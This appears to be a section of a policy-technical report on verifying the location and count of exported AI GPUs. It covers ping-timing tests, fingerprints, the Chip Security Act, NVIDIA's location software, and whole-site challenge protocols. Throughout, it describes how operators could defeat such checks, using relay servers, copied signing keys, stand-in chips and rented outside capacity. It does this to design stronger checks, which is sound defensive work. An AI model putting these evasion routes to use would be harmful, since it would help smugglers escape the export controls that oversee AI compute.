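In practice, the size of the circles depends on the network and on the number of landmarks nearby. In June 2026 Faruk Alpay and Taylan Alpay reported measurements in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They assumed a customer who rents a GPU and can run programs on it, but can't access its signed reports and doesn't trust the provider's description of it. They rented five NVIDIA GPUs (a V100, an H200, a B200, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000) and reported location tests for three machines.

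They used the formula above, with the signal travelling at two-thirds of the speed of light and no time subtracted for processing. To test it, they checked whether the circles ruled out decoys, which were other cities where the machine might have been.

| Machine | Landmarks that gave usable replies | Radius of tightest circle | Reported distance from claimed site | Decoys rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
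| Machine in Sofia | 30 of 48 | 3,168 km | Not given | 9 of 11 |
| V100 | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km | 11 of 11 |
| B200 | 168 | 79 km | Within 44 km | 11 of 11 |

In the Sofia test, even the fastest reply was slow enough that the machine could have been over 3,000 km away, and the circles couldn't rule out Reykjavik. (The list of 11 cities includes Sofia itself, so the correct count seems to be 9 of 10 decoys ruled out.) Alpay and Alpay resolved the doubt by noting that the machine's traffic entered a large content network in Sofia and that its address belonged to a Bulgarian internet provider. Both facts describe the network connection, so they would also be true of a relay in Sofia.

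The other two tests used RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices around the world. The device nearest the B200 got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which gives the 79 km circle. The 44 km figure seems to be the distance between the result and the claimed site, and an operator might be able to hide a larger move. The V100 had no device that close, so its result was worse.

Rejecting every decoy was fairly easy because the sites on the Sofia list were mostly cities on other continents. A regulator would care more about a false site a few hundred kilometres away, across a border.

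One of the 169 devices that reached the B200 reported a reply in under a millisecond, which is physically impossible from its distant registered position. Somebody had presumably registered it in the wrong place, and Alpay and Alpay discarded it because it disagreed with all the others. Discarding it is reasonable if the error was an accident, but an operator could deliberately set up several devices with false positions. A regulator would do better to run its own landmarks and inspect them.

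### Can a fingerprint close the relay gap?

Alpay and Alpay argue that a hardware fingerprint prevents relays from defeating network timing. Their program measures how long each of the GPU's processing units takes to reach different parts of memory, and a certificate combines the resulting map with the network timings under one hash. A device near the landmark wouldn't have the right map.

The argument fails because the timed reply doesn't come from the GPU. In the B200 test, the landmarks timed how quickly an open network port on the host responded, and any computer can respond to a connection request. An operator could therefore do the following:

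1. It leaves a cheap server at the claimed site and moves the GPU abroad.
2. When the landmarks connect, the server answers them itself, within a millisecond.
3. When the customer sends the fingerprinting program to the same address, the server forwards it to the GPU.
4. The GPU runs the program and returns its true map, which the server passes on.

The certificate would contain fast replies and the correct fingerprint. Hashing them together shows that nobody changed either one later, but it doesn't show that they came from the same machine. The fingerprint prevents a narrower fraud, in which the operator runs the program on a different GPU near the landmark.

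Alpay and Alpay offer only thin evidence that their method can identify an individual chip. They compared one RTX 5090 with one RTX PRO 6000, and the method assigned all 358 processing units to the correct chip. But these are different products, with 170 and 188 processing units and different amounts of cache, so they are much easier to tell apart than two chips of the same model. For that harder task, Alpay and Alpay cite earlier research by others. Their own results are better evidence that a customer can check a chip's model. The V100's memory behaved as a single block, while the H200's and B200's each split into two halves, with an extra delay of about 30 clock cycles for crossing between them.

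The map varied by a median of 0.09 clock cycles during the six-hour test, so an operator with one recording could resubmit it with a little noise added, unless the program changes its test each time. An operator under investigation is not a cooperative host, and Alpay and Alpay say that their certificate suits cooperative hosts and is not tamper-proof.

To close the gap, the landmark would have to time the fingerprint itself. One full measurement of the B200's memory takes about 2.5 seconds, and Tee and Happel's fingerprinting program takes 2.9 seconds. If the running time of a 2.5-second program varied by 1%, or 25 milliseconds, the chip's distance would be uncertain by 2,500 km. The fingerprint would have to finish in about a millisecond, or take a time that the regulator could predict to within a millisecond and that the operator couldn't shorten.

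### CSET's assessment

These weaknesses matter less for finding smuggled chips than for getting proof that would hold up against a determined state. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, needs to find smuggled chips. By one estimate, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A chip may pass from its designer through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and anyone along the way can divert it.

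In October 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an assessment of ways to check where exported chips are. Feldgoise summarised it in an interview, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They considered physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes GPS, ping timing and inferring a position from the networks a chip connects to.

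Only physical inspections and ping timing met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. They recommend that BIS initially accept any method that meets the criteria, and see inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up leads from pings.

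CSET, too, thinks pings have serious limits. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's estimate that they are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is roughly a third of a millisecond in fibre, so pings can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. They also can't show who is using a chip, and the user may be a Chinese company renting it from abroad.

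The cost comparison seems most convincing for ordinary smugglers, who probably can't extract a key. If an operator can extract one, the pings won't reveal that the chip has moved, but an inspector who visits the site may still notice that it is missing. Feldgoise argues only that location checks would give BIS leads and force smugglers to spend money on evasion. He thinks this expense might deter some of them, but considers the size of that effect unknowable.

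The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had reached a similar conclusion earlier in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which judges timing the most promising approach and harder to falsify than GPS. A GPS receiver only picks up satellite signals, so an operator can feed it fake ones or have the host report false coordinates. GPS is far more precise, but IAPS considers timing precise enough for export controls. It also found that a software-only version was feasible in the near future and relatively cheap.

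IAPS recommends combining the timing with a central chip registry. A smuggler has no reason to let a stolen chip answer at all, and without a list of the chips that should answer, the regulator wouldn't notice that one was missing. Even with a registry, somebody has to follow up each case, because some of the chips that don't answer will be broken, in storage or offline for repairs.

### The critics and the Chip Security Act

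In the United States, the argument has centred on the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, that version would require high-performance AI chips to have security mechanisms before export, which might include periodic location checks with a server. It would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

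Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale and that a chip's location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore might serve an American company's regional customers or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

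The feasibility objection has not held up well. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately assured him the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). He had nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to the magazine's request to confirm this. But the basic method needs only servers and software, and periodic pings are less demanding than real-time tracking. The objection about context is stronger and is supported by CSET's finding that pings can't identify a chip's user.

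Other critics feared government surveillance. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that the location data would stay with companies, which would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This protects customers' privacy, but it leaves the checking to companies that profit from selling the chips. A regulator that wanted independent evidence would need to send its own challenges.

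The bill may not lead to timing checks. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require a mechanism on exported chips that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted them. The department would choose from about four options, including pings and periodic on-site audits. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random and that an operator could prepare for a scheduled audit. The objection is sound because a fixed schedule of challenges fails for the same reason.

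By July 2026 lawmakers were trying to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The Chip Security Act was among the chip bills being considered for the defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a set of bills restricting chip sales to China (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Negotiators were expected to release the defence bill's final text that month.

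### NVIDIA's own location software

NVIDIA has itself begun to require location checks. On 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive testified to Scott's committee about smuggling, it announced that "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which it introduced in 2025 and says covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Customers use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. NVIDIA will also continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

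Stanciuc (2026) relates in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that Bloomberg's reporters saw the announcement as a shift from NVIDIA's past opposition to tighter controls. NVIDIA gave no start date and didn't list the models covered. Voltgrid News also relays the claim that the attestation the software relies on works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. If so, the software leaves out the H100, even though an H100 can sign reports.

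NVIDIA doesn't explain in its announcement how the software determines a location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations Under Export* (2026) states that the software uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications. An auditor would need to know who generates the nonce, who times the reply, and whether it comes from the GPU or from the customer's host. If the host answers, a customer could pass the check with a server in the right building while the GPUs are in another country, as in the tests on rented machines.

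## Challenging a whole site at once

An operator can easily use a stand-in when answering a challenge takes almost no work. A small server can reply to a ping on behalf of a GPU, and a compliant chip can sign a report for a forbidden one in about a second and then sign another. The regulator can make this harder by adding a task to the challenge that needs the whole chip for, say, two minutes. A chip can't work on another chip's answer while it is fully occupied with its own. If the regulator challenges every chip at the same time, the operator has no idle chips left to use as stand-ins.

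### Why the challenges have to overlap

Suppose the regulator accepts an answer from any genuine chip with good measurements. The site has 800 compliant chips and 200 forbidden ones. The task takes 115 seconds and the deadline is 120 seconds, so no chip can finish two tasks in time. We assume for now that only a compliant chip can produce an acceptable answer.

If the regulator challenges the chips one by one, a single compliant chip can answer for all 1,000. That chip would need about 33 hours to do so, and the other 999 would never have to stop work.

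Random sampling does not expose the forbidden chips. A sample of 20 chips has a 98.9% chance of including at least one forbidden chip, and it includes four on average, but the operator needs only 20 answers and has 800 chips that can supply them.

| Chips challenged together | Forbidden chips among them, on average | Answers the operator can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 20 | 4 | 0 |
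| 800 | 160 | 0 |
| 801 | 160 | 1 |
| 900 | 180 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 200 |

The operator runs short only when the regulator challenges more than 800 chips at once. If only five chips were forbidden, the regulator would have to challenge at least 996 at once.

### What sampling achieves with named keys

If each answer must be signed with the key of the chip that the regulator challenged, and the operator hasn't copied any keys, an idle compliant chip can't answer in that chip's place. A sample of 20 then has a 98.9% chance of exposing a violation. Twenty ordinary signed reports are enough for this, without the two-minute task, provided the deadline is too short for the operator to restore the permitted configuration.

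Small violations take longer to find. If five of the 1,000 chips are forbidden, a daily sample of 20 has a 9.6% chance of including at least one, which rises to 95% over 30 days. Challenging all 1,000 by name would find them on the first day.

### Who does the work and who signs

An H100 signs any nonce its host supplies, so the operator can produce an acceptable answer by having a forbidden chip F do the calculation and then having a compliant chip G sign a report with a hash of F's result as the nonce. Signing takes G about a second, so the 800 compliant chips are enough to sign all 1,000 answers.

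As with distance bounding, the chip's firmware would have to sign only results it had calculated itself. An approved program in a confidential virtual machine could do the same job if it had an encrypted session with the GPU. Otherwise, the round shows only that the operator had the equivalent of 1,000 GPUs free for two minutes. This is still useful because the forbidden chips had to interrupt their other work, and an operator that had secretly sold 200 chips would have to find replacements.

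Checking names does not help the regulator if the chips' keys have been copied. The forbidden chips do the calculations while a program uses copies of their keys to sign reports with good measurements.

### Filling the memory

The idea of occupying a device's whole memory comes from work on small wireless sensors. Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), wanted to be sure no malware remained on a sensor before installing new software. Their verifier sends as many random bits as the memory can hold, and the device sends them all back. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that returns all of it has no room for anything else, apart from a small program in read-only memory.

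The device can shorten its reply by returning a hash instead, but with an ordinary hash, a cheating device could hash each piece of data as it arrived and then discard it. Perito and Tsudik therefore use a keyed hash, with the last random bits as the key, so the device can't begin the hash until it has received everything else. On a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the data took about 59 seconds and the fastest of three keyed hashes took 28 seconds.

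Filling the memory of 1,000 H100s, with 80 GB each, requires 80 terabytes of random data, which takes about 18 hours to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. A regulator would prefer to send each chip a 32-byte nonce and have the chip generate the data from it. But a cheating chip could then store only the nonce and regenerate any piece of data when the regulator asked for it.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a way around this, which the engineering firm has begun to test on servers with NVIDIA H200s. Each stored value is a hash of its position number and several earlier values, so recalculating one value means recalculating many others first. Once the memory is full, the verifier asks for values at random positions. The deadline gives the device enough time to look up a value but not to recalculate it. If a cheat can compute q hashes within the deadline, and recalculating any of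 the stored values takes at least γ hashes, the scheme needs

q < γ

In Amodo Design's tests, the server's CPU computed 40.9 million hashes per second. With a deadline of 1 millisecond, q is 40,900, so the designers set γ to the next power of two, 65,536. A regulator working over a 30-millisecond internet connection would need a γ of about 2.1 million. This would increase the work for each stored value by roughly 70%, according to Amodo Design's scaling rule.

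The method is slow because the device has to calculate and discard many intermediate values. One of Amodo Design's examples requires about 2,000 hashes for each value stored. The firm estimates that wiping all the volatile memory in one tray of a GB200, a newer NVIDIA system, would take 43 minutes, and that wiping the disks would take more than 24 hours. The drive it tested was advertised as writing 4,000 megabytes per second but averaged about 160 over a full terabyte. The firm also notes that all the devices have to be wiped together, or the operator could move data from one to another and back.

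A regulator that just wants to count chips has to prove only that each answer uses up the memory and time of one GPU. It doesn't have to prove that the operator has erased everything, so a forbidden job could survive on disk and resume afterwards.

The task must distinguish the GPU's memory from the host's. A server with eight GPUs may have 2 terabytes of ordinary memory, enough to hold the data for 25 H100s. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* tests which memory holds the data by storing 60 GB of random data on an H100 and sending new nonces at unpredictable times. The GPU must hash each nonce together with the data. Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host's memory. When a language model with 72 billion parameters ran on the same GPU, there wasn't room for both, and the delay revealed this.

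This test slows other work very little, but its data takes up three-quarters of an 80 GB GPU's memory, even between challenges. The paper gives no rates for false alarms or missed violations. Its fingerprint identifies only the GPU's model, so another H100 could answer instead.

### Filling the processors

The alternative is to occupy the chip's processors. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) did this on NVIDIA's A100, the generation before the H100, to check a GPU's software without relying on a secret key in the hardware. A protected program on the host's CPU sends the GPU a random challenge and times its answer. The GPU uses the challenge to calculate a checksum of the checksum program itself, reading the code in an unpredictable order.

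The program runs 2,048 threads on each of the A100's 108 multiprocessors and assigns 32 registers to each thread, which uses every register on the chip. It is also written to keep the processors busy on nearly every clock cycle. An attacker who alters the program or runs something beside it therefore slows it down. Without tampering, a run took 0.4941 seconds on average, and the researchers set the limit at 0.4964 seconds. Adding one no-op instruction to the program's main loop raised the minimum time to 0.4966 seconds.

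Those figures come from a version without one of SAGE's main defences. An attacker could run an altered copy of the program while calculating the checksum of the original. To prevent this, the full version rewrites some of its own instructions as it runs. The A100 couldn't load the new instructions fast enough, so the program used only 75% of the GPU's capacity, leaving spare capacity that an attacker could use. Ivanov and colleagues believe a GPU manufacturer could fix this.

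SAGE also can't distinguish a GPU from an identical idle one in the next rack. Its time limit is 2.3 milliseconds above the average, so it leaves room for the local round trip of 0.264 milliseconds that Ozga and colleagues cited. Ivanov and colleagues suggest adjusting the length of the checksum until the margin is smaller than the network delay. If the regulator challenges all the GPUs together, the one in the next rack is busy with its own checksum. But the checksum covers only 512 kilobytes, so a forbidden model could stay in the GPU's memory throughout. A task for counting chips should fill both the memory and the processors.

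### Checking 1,000 answers

The regulator has to know the right answer to each task. Ivanov and colleagues needed 21.6 seconds on an AMD server to verify a checksum that the GPU had calculated in half a second. At that rate, verifying 1,000 answers would take six hours. A regulator with its own GPUs could instead repeat the calculations on them after the round. Repeating 1,000 two-minute tasks would take one GPU 33 hours, so two could keep up with a daily round.

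Sampling is safe at this stage because the operator has already submitted all 1,000 answers and can't know which ones the regulator will check. If 200 are wrong, recomputing a random 20 has a 98.9% chance of revealing at least one wrong answer and takes a single GPU 40 minutes.

Some tasks are also easier to check than to perform. *Timing and Memory Telemetry* includes tests in which the GPU multiplies two large matrices. The verifier multiplies the claimed product by a random vector, then multiplies the same vector by one original matrix and the result by the other, and compares the two answers. For matrices with 32,768 rows, five such checks need about 2,000 times less arithmetic than repeating the multiplication. However, the verifier needs the full product, which is about 4 GB per chip.

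### How the operator can still find spare capacity

Counting works only if the operator can't use chips outside the site. The nonce and the answer are each a few dozen bytes, so using a GPU on another continent would add a delay of perhaps a fifth of a second, which is negligible against a 120-second deadline. At $3 per GPU-hour, for example, renting 200 GPUs for an hour would cost $600. If the regulator chose its times at random, the operator would have to keep the GPUs ready all day, which would cost $14,400. An operator with a second data centre could spend less by pausing ordinary work there.

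Perito and Tsudik assume that the device gets no outside help and suggest jamming its radio to ensure this. At a data centre, the regulator could install its own equipment on site and disconnect the outside network during the round. That equipment could also send real random data instead of nonces. To get help with 200 chips, the operator would then have to send out 16 terabytes, which takes 3.6 hours over a 10-gigabit link. Checking names against the registry is simpler, since rented chips aren't listed there.

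Faster chips cause a similar problem. NVIDIA's B200 has more than twice the memory and memory bandwidth of an H100, so it could probably do two H100 tasks in the time allowed. A hundred unregistered B200s could cover for all 200 forbidden chips. The regulator can give larger tasks to faster chips only if it knows about them.

The operator could also divide the work. If the tasks can be split into independent pieces, 800 chips can do the work of 1,000 in 1.25 times as long, or 144 seconds, which misses the deadline. But if only 41 chips are missing, the other 959 can share the extra work and barely finish in time. To counter this, the regulator can shorten the 5-second margin, or design the task so that all parts of the chip constantly need one another's results. Dividing such a task between two chips would slow it down too much.

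Unpredictable nonces prevent the operator from calculating answers in advance. Each chip also needs its own nonce, because two identical tasks would have the same answer and one chip could calculate it for both. Perito and Tsudik found this weakness when they extended their protocol to a group of sensors, and they fixed it by giving each sensor a different key.

Variations in network delay (jitter) matter much less here than in distance measurements, because a few tenths of a second make no difference when the margin is 5 seconds. Jitter becomes a serious obstacle if the regulator wants to show that data is in one particular server. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives 70 to 200 nanoseconds for reading a server's own memory and 1 to 2 microseconds for fetching data from another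 server. Measuring that difference requires a timing device right beside the server, and Cankaya knows of no demonstration of this. The alternative is to disconnect the servers from one another during the test.

### The cost in computing time

A two-minute challenge once a day takes up 2 of the day's 1,440 minutes, or 0.14%. Across 1,000 chips this comes to 33 chip-hours a day, equivalent to keeping 1.4 chips permanently switched off. The loss is larger if a job has to save its data before the challenge and reload it afterwards.

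Because one missing chip can hold up a training job on all 1,000, the timing of the challenges matters more than their length.

| Daily procedure | Time the job is stopped | Share of the day |
|---|---|---|
| All chips together | 2 minutes | 0.14% |
| All chips together, plus 10 minutes to save and restart | 12 minutes | 0.83% |
| 20 chips, each at a different time | 40 minutes | 2.8% |
| All chips, each at a different time | 2,000 minutes | The job never runs |

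Challenging all the chips together is therefore the most secure arrangement and the least burdensome for an honest operator. Amodo Design's 43-minute wipe would take up 3% of the computing time if the regulator required it daily, or 0.4% if weekly.

### One complete round

The following round combines these ideas with the earlier checks. It assumes that the chips reveal their identities, number their reports, and sign only task results they calculated themselves. The H100 doesn't meet all these conditions.

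1. **Draw the nonces.** At a random, unannounced time, the regulator draws a separate 32-byte nonce for each of the 1,000 chips. This stops replayed reports and answers calculated in advance. The random time also keeps the operator from restoring the permitted configuration beforehand.
2. **Send them together.** The regulator sends all the nonces within a few seconds from a server near the site and records when it sent each one. This stops one chip from doing several chips' tasks in turn.
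3. **Time the answers.** A brief exchange with each chip before the task limits how far away it can be, which exposes a chip that has moved abroad. The regulator then rejects any task result that arrives after 120 seconds. The task takes 115 seconds, so an operator who needs more than 5 seconds to restore the permitted firmware will miss the deadline.
4. **Check the signatures and keys.** The regulator verifies each signature and its certificate chain, and compares the nonce and the measurements with the expected values. This stops forged or edited reports and exposes chips that report a forbidden configuration.
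5. **Look for duplicates and counter jumps.** Two answers with the same identity mean that one key has signed for two chips. A report number that hasn't risen suggests that someone is using a copied key. A jump from 57 to 400 means that the chip has signed 342 reports that the regulator never received, perhaps to build up a stock for later use.
6. **Compare with the registry.** The identity in each answer must belong to the chip that was sent that nonce, and the registry must list that chip at this site. This stops the cuckoo attack and keeps rented chips from standing in.
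7. **Repeat some of the tasks.** The regulator recalculates a random sample of the results on its own GPUs. This exposes an operator who skipped the work and submitted made-up results.

Some honest chips will also fail. SAGE's limit rejects about 0.5% of honest runs, which would mean about five false alarms among 1,000 chips, and other chips may be out for repair. With named keys, the regulator can send new challenges to only the chips that failed. If it accepts answers from any genuine chip, it has to challenge the whole site again, because otherwise the chips that passed could answer for the ones that failed.
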